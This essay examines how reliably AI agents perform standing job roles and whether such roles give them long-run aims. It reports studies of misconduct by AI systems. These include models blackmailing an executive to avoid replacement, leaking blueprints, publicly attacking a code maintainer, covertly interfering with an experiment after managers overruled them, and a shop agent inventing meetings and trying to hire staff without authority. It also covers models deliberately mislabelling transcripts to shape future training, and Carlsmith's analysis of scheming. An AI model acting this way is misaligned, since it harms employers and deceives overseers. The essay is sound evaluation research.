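Agents do better in *Agents' Last Exam*, a test of 122 professional tasks with verifiable results. In late 2026, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* listed a top pass rate of 45.9%. The same agent scored 77.4% on a measure that presumably gives credit for partly correct work. If so, the agent often gets most of a task right, but a person still has to find and fix the rest.

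Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index* excludes projects that involve dealing directly with clients, such as customer service, and projects whose results take a long time to judge. Brand and Burnham add that the agent gets a single prompt with all the relevant information and delivers its work once. They conclude that even very high scores would show that people could delegate more tasks, not that an agent could take over a whole profession.

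### What 95% means after 100 cases

Suppose an agent handles 95% of cases correctly, which would be an excellent result on any of the sales or freelance tests above. Someone who gives it a single task has a 5% risk of a bad result and will probably check it. An agent in a standing role handles case after case, often with nobody checking its answers. If the bug channel gets 20 reports a day, the agent will handle 100 in a working week and get about five wrong.

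With a success rate *s* and *n* cases, the expected number of failures is *n*(1 − *s*), which here is 100 × 0.05 = 5. If the cases are independent, the chance of no failures is

*s*ⁿ = 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6%. For a 95% chance of getting through 100 cases without a failure, the agent would need to succeed at about 99.95% of them.

Some coding agents already have success rates close to 95% on particular tests. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular tool for building websites, reported that Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 attempts at programming tasks, or 92%. At that rate, an agent handling 100 cases would fail at about eight, and its chance of completing all 100 without a failure would be about 1 in 4,000.

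Real failures aren't fully independent. Fable 5.1 passed 20 of the 21 Rails tasks at least once. It probably tried each task three times, in which case three of its five failures came from the one task it never solved. When failures cluster, the expected number stays the same, but the chance of a week without any is higher than the formula gives. Clustered failures are also easier to handle, because once the owner notices the pattern, they can add a rule that sends all cases of that type to a person. Until then, the agent may give the same wrong answer to every customer who asks the same question.

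An agent's success rate measures how often it fails, but not how much harm each failure does. Five clumsy replies to bug reports may do little harm, while one deleted database can outweigh the benefits of a year of good work.

### When the agent recognises a hard case

Escalation can remove most of these failures if the agent can tell which cases it would get wrong. Let *e* be the share of cases it would get wrong, *r* the share of those that it escalates, and *f* the share of the other cases that it escalates unnecessarily. If people handle the escalated cases correctly, then out of *n* cases

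failures = *n* × *e* × (1 − *r*)

and

cases for people = *n* × [*e* × *r* + (1 − *e*) × *f*].

The table uses 100 independent cases and an error rate of 5%. The values of *r* and *f* are invented.

| How the agent escalates | Cases for people | Expected failures | Chance of no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 5 | 0.6% |
| It catches 80% of its hard cases and escalates 10% of the rest | 13.5 | 1 | 37% |
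| It escalates the same number at random | 13.5 | 4.3 | 1.2% |
| It catches all of its hard cases and no others | 5 | 0 | 100% |

The second and third agents create the same amount of work for staff, but one prevents four failures and the other prevents less than one. An agent that is most confident when it is wrong could do worse than chance, because it would escalate easy cases and keep all five of the cases it fails. A buyer who looks only at the handover rate can't tell these agents apart.

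Agents are still unreliable at noticing what they don't know. HiL-Bench tests whether they recognise missing information and ask a suitable question. In October 2026, Scale Labs scored the top model, Muse Wonder 1.0, at 79.7 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3. These scores can't simply replace *r* in the formula, because an agent can also fail when it has all the information it needs.

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes a related problem. The model sometimes stopped tasks before finishing them because it underestimated how much context it had left. It also omitted details from its notes that it would need later, and didn't detect the gaps. Newer models may behave differently, but an agent that doesn't detect such problems won't escalate them.

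Having a second model check the work helps, within limits. The Center for AI Safety found that agents overrated their own work and that a separate critic improved the results. But when it tried replacing the human judges with an AI, the AI accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. By the human standard, at least 65% of the projects the AI accepted should have failed. A company that relied on such a judge to decide what needed human attention would let a lot of bad work through.

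The owner can also use escalation rules that don't depend on the agent's confidence, such as a refund limit, and have staff check a random sample of the cases the agent didn't escalate.

### Months of work and the edge of the role

None of these tests lasts as long as a job. The Remote Labor Index allows 24 hours for a project, and CORPGEN's simulated office workers were tested for one day. An agent in the bug channel might have to rely in June on notes it made in January, even though the product, the staff and its own model have changed since then. Klarna's assistant has been working for much longer than any of these tests lasted, but the company's figures mainly cover the assistant's workload and the money it saves, not how often its answers are right.

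The tests also specify the agent's task, so they don't measure whether it can choose the right one. Suppose 40 messages arrive overnight, most of them about a misaligned button and one about customers being charged twice. A good engineer would start with the payments. An agent that started with the button could fix it perfectly and pass a programming test, despite having chosen the wrong job.

These tests also don't measure whether an agent can identify requests outside its role. CRMArena-Pro comes closest with its confidential questions, but a request can be outside an agent's role without involving confidential information. For example, a customer might ask for a refund in the bug channel and include all the necessary details. Even if the agent could write a good reply, it should pass the message on because the owner has assigned refunds to another team.

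Companies differ on which messages an agent should deal with, pass on or ignore, so a public test could hardly measure how well it chooses. A buyer can test this with a few hundred old messages from the channel where the agent will work. First, the people who handled those messages mark what the agent should do with each one and which are urgent. The agent then sorts the same messages in the order they arrived, without sending anything. The buyer should count the urgent messages it ignored separately, since a few of those could matter more than all its other mistakes.

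## Whether a standing role gives an agent long-run aims: an email agent and a shopkeeper

Suppose the agent in the bug channel starts working on a login fault in March and is still working on it in June. A model with no aims beyond the current session could do this if each session began with the same role description and a note reading "login fault still open". The agent's persistence therefore doesn't show that it has a long-run aim of fixing the fault.

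The other possibility is that training has given the model itself an aim that extends months ahead. An owner who has a change of mind can end an aim that exists only in text by deleting the text, but an aim in the model would survive the deletion and might give the model a reason to resist it.

### Goals that reach past training

Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later. Training directly penalises a model for ignoring consequences that fall within a certain period after an action, and the report calls this period an "episode". If a company trains a model from 1 January to 1 July, no episode can last longer than six months, because nothing that happens after 1 July can affect the training. A beyond-episode goal is a goal about what happens after the episode ends.

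A training episode needn't be the same length as a session in which the model is used. A model trained on month-long projects could care about next week without having a beyond-episode goal, but a model trained only on five-minute conversations would have such a goal if it cared about tomorrow.

Developers can also misjudge how long an episode is. Carlsmith describes a game in which an agent can take 1 point for itself each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. In experiments of this kind, some simple agents learned to take the point, but others, trained with Q-learning, gave it up almost 90% of the time. A developer who treats each day as an episode may therefore unknowingly train a model to pursue reward beyond that day.

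Carlsmith gives several reasons to expect beyond-episode goals, meaning goals about what happens after a training episode ends. One is that goals don't have time limits unless something adds them. A model that gets five minutes for a maths problem may learn the goal of getting the problem solved, with no deadline. Companies also want long-run results, but they can't train a model on thousands of year-long attempts to raise profits. They may instead reward actions that look likely to raise profits next year. Even if this produces a model with a long-run aim, it may be the wrong one, because several aims can lead to the same actions today.

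The main argument against expecting a model to develop long-run goals is that training doesn't directly push it towards them, and penalises them whenever they reduce its reward. A model given five minutes to work on a problem would score badly if it spent them writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem this century. Developers can also offer a model a choice between a gain now and a larger gain after the episode, then train it not to wait. Carlsmith warns that this works less well once the model understands that it is in training, because a model with a long-run goal might take the immediate gain to keep training from changing that goal.

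Carlsmith's gut estimate was a roughly 25% chance that a somewhat better-than-human model, trained on varied long tasks, would perform well in training largely as a strategy for gaining power. For this to happen, the model would need a goal that extends beyond the training episode, and it would also have to understand its situation and conclude that playing along was worthwhile.

A digital employee can work for months without long-run aims of its own. Carlsmith suggests that companies may get long-run behaviour by building agents around a language model and letting users set goals that the model was never directly trained to achieve. He adds that such agents could still deceive people or seek power in pursuit of those goals.

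### An email agent facing replacement

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models in a simulated office job. Each played "Alex", an agent that oversaw a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. Nobody told Alex to do anything harmful. The researchers varied two conditions:

- **Replacement.** In some runs, Alex read that the company would replace it with another model that day. In others, emails said clearly that it would not be replaced.
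- **A conflict of goals.** In some runs, Alex's instructions said "Your primary goal is to serve American interests", while the company was moving to a global strategy. In others, Alex had no assigned goal and no disagreement with the company.

In the blackmail scenario, Alex also learned that Kyle, the executive behind the replacement, was having an affair. In the espionage scenario, someone claiming to be from a rival company that shared Alex's goal asked for confidential defence blueprints. The table shows the percentage of 100 runs in which each model did the harmful thing.

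| Model | Blackmail: replacement and goal conflict | Blackmail: replacement only | Espionage: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 73 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87 | 63 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86 | 45 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 | 51 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79 | 25 | 17 |
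| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67 | 6 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51 | 38 | 88 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10 | 1 | 19 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 | 0 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 44 |

In a control without the threat or the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak occurred in a single run of Llama 4 Maverick. The harmful behaviour was therefore a response to the situation rather than a general habit.

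For some models, blackmail depended mostly on the assigned goal. GPT-4.1 blackmailed Kyle in 80% of runs when it had a goal that the company was abandoning, but never when it faced only replacement by a model with the same priorities. Claude Opus 4 often blackmailed him even without such a goal. Its reasons for resisting replacement are unclear. Anthropic suspects a mixture of causes across the models: a desire to survive, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up. One model wrote that "Self-preservation is critical", but it could have written this because it had a lasting aim or because it was continuing a dramatic story.

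The researchers also gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals in the espionage scenario, in four opposing pairs. It leaked documents in 57% of runs when its goal was to serve American interests and in 60% when its goal was to share benefits globally. A model with its own lasting commitment to either side probably wouldn't leak at such similar rates under both goals. The goal still mattered somewhat, since the rate ranged from 2% for putting ethical principles first to 84% for individual autonomy.

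Instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information reduced Claude Opus 4's rate of blackmail from 96% to 37% and its rate of espionage from 96% to 75%. Because the instructions did not eliminate either behavior, a company that gave an agent this job would need software to hold its outgoing emails for approval.

### How much the test can show

One objection is that the researchers pushed the models into blackmail. They adjusted the prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely in two Claude models, and removed the decent alternatives. For example, employees had already failed to change Kyle's mind, and the chief executive was unreachable. Anthropic concedes this, and says that mentioning the affair right next to the shutdown may have prompted the models to use it.

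Anthropic replies that realism might make things worse. In a separate test of 500 runs, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being evaluated. This is some evidence that the model wasn't blackmailing just because it thought it was being tested. But the researchers didn't control which answer it gave, so whatever led it to call a run real may also have made blackmail more likely. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

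The study therefore shows that these models could turn against an employer under pressure, but its rates are weak evidence of how often that would happen in an ordinary office. Anthropic knew of no real cases at the time, but *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites one since then. After a volunteer project rejected code from an autonomous OpenClaw agent, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to pressure him into accepting the code.

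Newer Claude models do much better on the original blackmail test. Claw Times, a secondary source, reports that Anthropic cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in early experiments by training on documents about Claude's character, stories of AIs behaving well and examples of difficult advice, and that later models reached a perfect score. But a low blackmail rate on a familiar test doesn't guarantee good behavior elsewhere. Claw Times also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like those in the test, had a rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models.

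Lynch and colleagues looked for other failures in models from 2026. In one scenario, an agent's managers at a fictional AI laboratory had overruled its objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in another 8. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did, though many interfered openly. The researchers had tailored the scenario to a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these figures aren't a fair ranking.

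The agent's instructions said it had worked on the project for two months, but that history existed only in text. In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe in most detail, Gemini started with a short log, read its supposed old messages and took up the objection it found there. A real digital employee could do the same with its notes. If they describe an unresolved dispute with a manager, the agent may resume it in a new session, even if the model had no view on it beforehand.

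### A shopkeeper told to make a profit

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius, in an experiment called Project Vend. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, while people filled the fridge. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, under which Claudius had to "generate profits", would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0, and could place orders only up to a set size.

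Claudius lost money. According to Anthropic, when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave away products and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. When an employee pointed out that almost all the customers were getting the staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

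An agent aiming for long-run profit would have behaved very differently. Anthropic attributes the behavior to training that had made the model too eager to help whoever was asking. If so, the model brought a lasting tendency to the job, but it was a tendency to please the customer in the current conversation, without regard to what that would later cost the business.

Claudius also became confused about what it was. On 31 March 2025 it invented a conversation with a supplier's employee, and the next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. It later recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never happened, and used that meeting to explain the episode.

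In the second phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, even as the business expanded to New York and London. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before placing an order.

One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes became more realistic. Anthropic describes this as "forcing" Claudius to follow procedures, though the requirement was an instruction in the prompt. Purchases had a stricter limit, because Claudius had no access to a payment interface and had to go through a person.

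A second AI agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive. It set targets such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report to it. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, tripled refunds and doubled store credits. The two agents also sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks Cash may have done more harm than good, partly because it ran on the same model as Claudius and tended to miss the same problems. Buyers who plan to have one agent supervise another could run into the same difficulty.

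Some of Claudius's remaining mistakes were about what it was allowed to do. After a report of shoplifting, it tried to hire an employee as a security guard, though it had no authority to hire anyone, and the $10 an hour it offered was below California's minimum wage. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, until an employee told them that American law bans such contracts.

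IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that the new model, instructions, tools and colleagues were introduced at the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed. By summer 2026, Lynch and colleagues were describing the shop as profitable.

### Simulated vending machines

Andon Labs had already simulated the same job in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which an agent runs a vending machine over a long period. Each task is simple, but the agents often performed worse as the run went on. According to IntuitionLabs, some models have since accumulated substantial sums over a simulated year.

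*AutoVend* (2026) makes the job harder. One agent manages 20 vending machines in places such as factories and flats, supplies them from a shared warehouse, and pays for each restocking visit. Four of the five AI agents tested did worse than a conventional program that managed stock by fixed rules.

The fixed-rule program has no aims, yet it managed the machines better than most of the agents. Good results over a long period are therefore poor evidence that a model has a long-run aim. An agent may also have such an aim and still do badly because it lacks the skill or memory to pursue it.

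### Maximising and bounded instructions

The wording of a role can still affect how much power an agent seeks. Carlsmith contrasts an instruction to "maximize the total paperclips across all time and space" with one to make three to five paperclips before 5 pm today. An agent given the first instruction could always use more resources, while an agent given the second can do almost everything it was asked to do without taking control of anything.

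The same reasoning applies to a shop. Suppose the owner asks for a profit of $500 this month and places no value on anything above that. If honest work has a 99% chance of reaching the target, lying to customers can raise the chance of success by at most one percentage point. If the owner instead asks for the highest possible balance, a lie that brings in another $200 is worth $200 however much the shop has already made. (The figures are invented.)

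A bounded role description for Claudius might read: "Stock these 20 products, charge 20% to 40% above cost, and ask a person before selling anything else." This would have prevented the sales below cost, if Claudius had followed it. It would also have ruled out some profitable special orders unless a person approved them.

Project Vend didn't compare the two kinds of wording. Claudius's record suggests that the danger of a profit instruction depends on the model. Claudius was told to make money but gave it away, while a more capable and less obliging model might pursue profit much further under the same instruction.

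A bounded target can also cause trouble. An agent told to sell 100 items by Friday might sell the last 30 at a loss on Thursday night. Carlsmith notes that even a modest task, such as solving a maths problem correctly, can lead a powerful system to use huge amounts of computing power checking its answer. Agents therefore need limits on their spending and methods as well as on their goals.

A standing role has no final deadline, but its owner can limit each task, for instance by asking the agent to sort today's bug reports and then stop. The owner should avoid giving the agent a goal to defend. Alex's instructions gave it a "primary goal" but no guidance on what to do if the company changed direction. In Simon's model the employer keeps the right to choose future tasks, and a role description can state this: "The company may change or end this role at any time, and helping it do so is part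 of your job." Anthropic likewise advises caution about strongly instructing models to pursue particular goals, and found that removing such language reduced the harmful behaviour.

### Telling a prompt effect from a lasting aim

Researchers can separate the two explanations by changing the text and the model independently:

| Experiment | If the aim comes from the text | If the aim is in the model |
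|---|---|---|
| Delete the role description and notes | The agent drops the aim | The agent returns to it when it has a chance |
| Give the same text to a different model | The new model takes up the aim | The new model may ignore it |
| Reverse the assigned goal | The agent serves the new goal | The agent keeps serving the old one |
| Offer a loss now for a gain after the job ends | The agent has no reason to accept | The agent may accept |

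Anthropic ran a version of the third experiment when it tested eight goals, and Claude Opus 4 mostly behaved as if the aim came from the text. It also resisted replacement when it had no assigned goal, which is harder to explain that way, but those runs don't show whether it would have resisted again in a new session with no record of the threat.

The strongest evidence of an aim that no prompt supplied comes from a test by Lynch and colleagues. They asked models to label transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as a request to help with mass surveillance. The models only had to record whether Claude followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always no. The researchers kept the transcripts the same and changed what they said would happen to the labels.

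Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases when told that a correct label would help train future models not to refuse, and in 16.7% when told that the wrong label would have that effect. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. Neither model was asked to protect future models' behaviour, but both changed their answers in ways that would do so. Some Claude models still gave wrong labels when they could decline, including Sonnet 4.6 in 26.7% of cases.

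This looks like a preference about events well beyond the session that the models already had when it began, though not necessarily a long-run plan. The prompt described what the label would do, so a model trained not to assist surveillance may simply have treated the label as assistance. The researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to consider morally important, so the much lower rates for other companies' models don't show that those models lack such preferences.

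Carlsmith points out that developers want models to have some concern for the distant future. For example, a model should refuse to help build a bomb even if nobody will set it off for ten years. A model's concern for later consequences is therefore not alarming in itself. It becomes a problem for an employer when the model acts on that concern by deceiving people, as the labelling models did, even though it could have declined openly.

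A model would give stronger evidence of a lasting aim if it pursued the same unassigned end in several unrelated jobs, with no notes to carry it over, and gave up something in each job to do so. Researchers could look for this by giving a model resources it can use freely in a closed environment and seeing what it does with them. Carlsmith calls this an "honest test", because it offers the model a real chance to get what it wants. But a model with a long-run aim might wait for a better opportunity, so seeing nothing unusual would be only weak evidence that it had no such aim.
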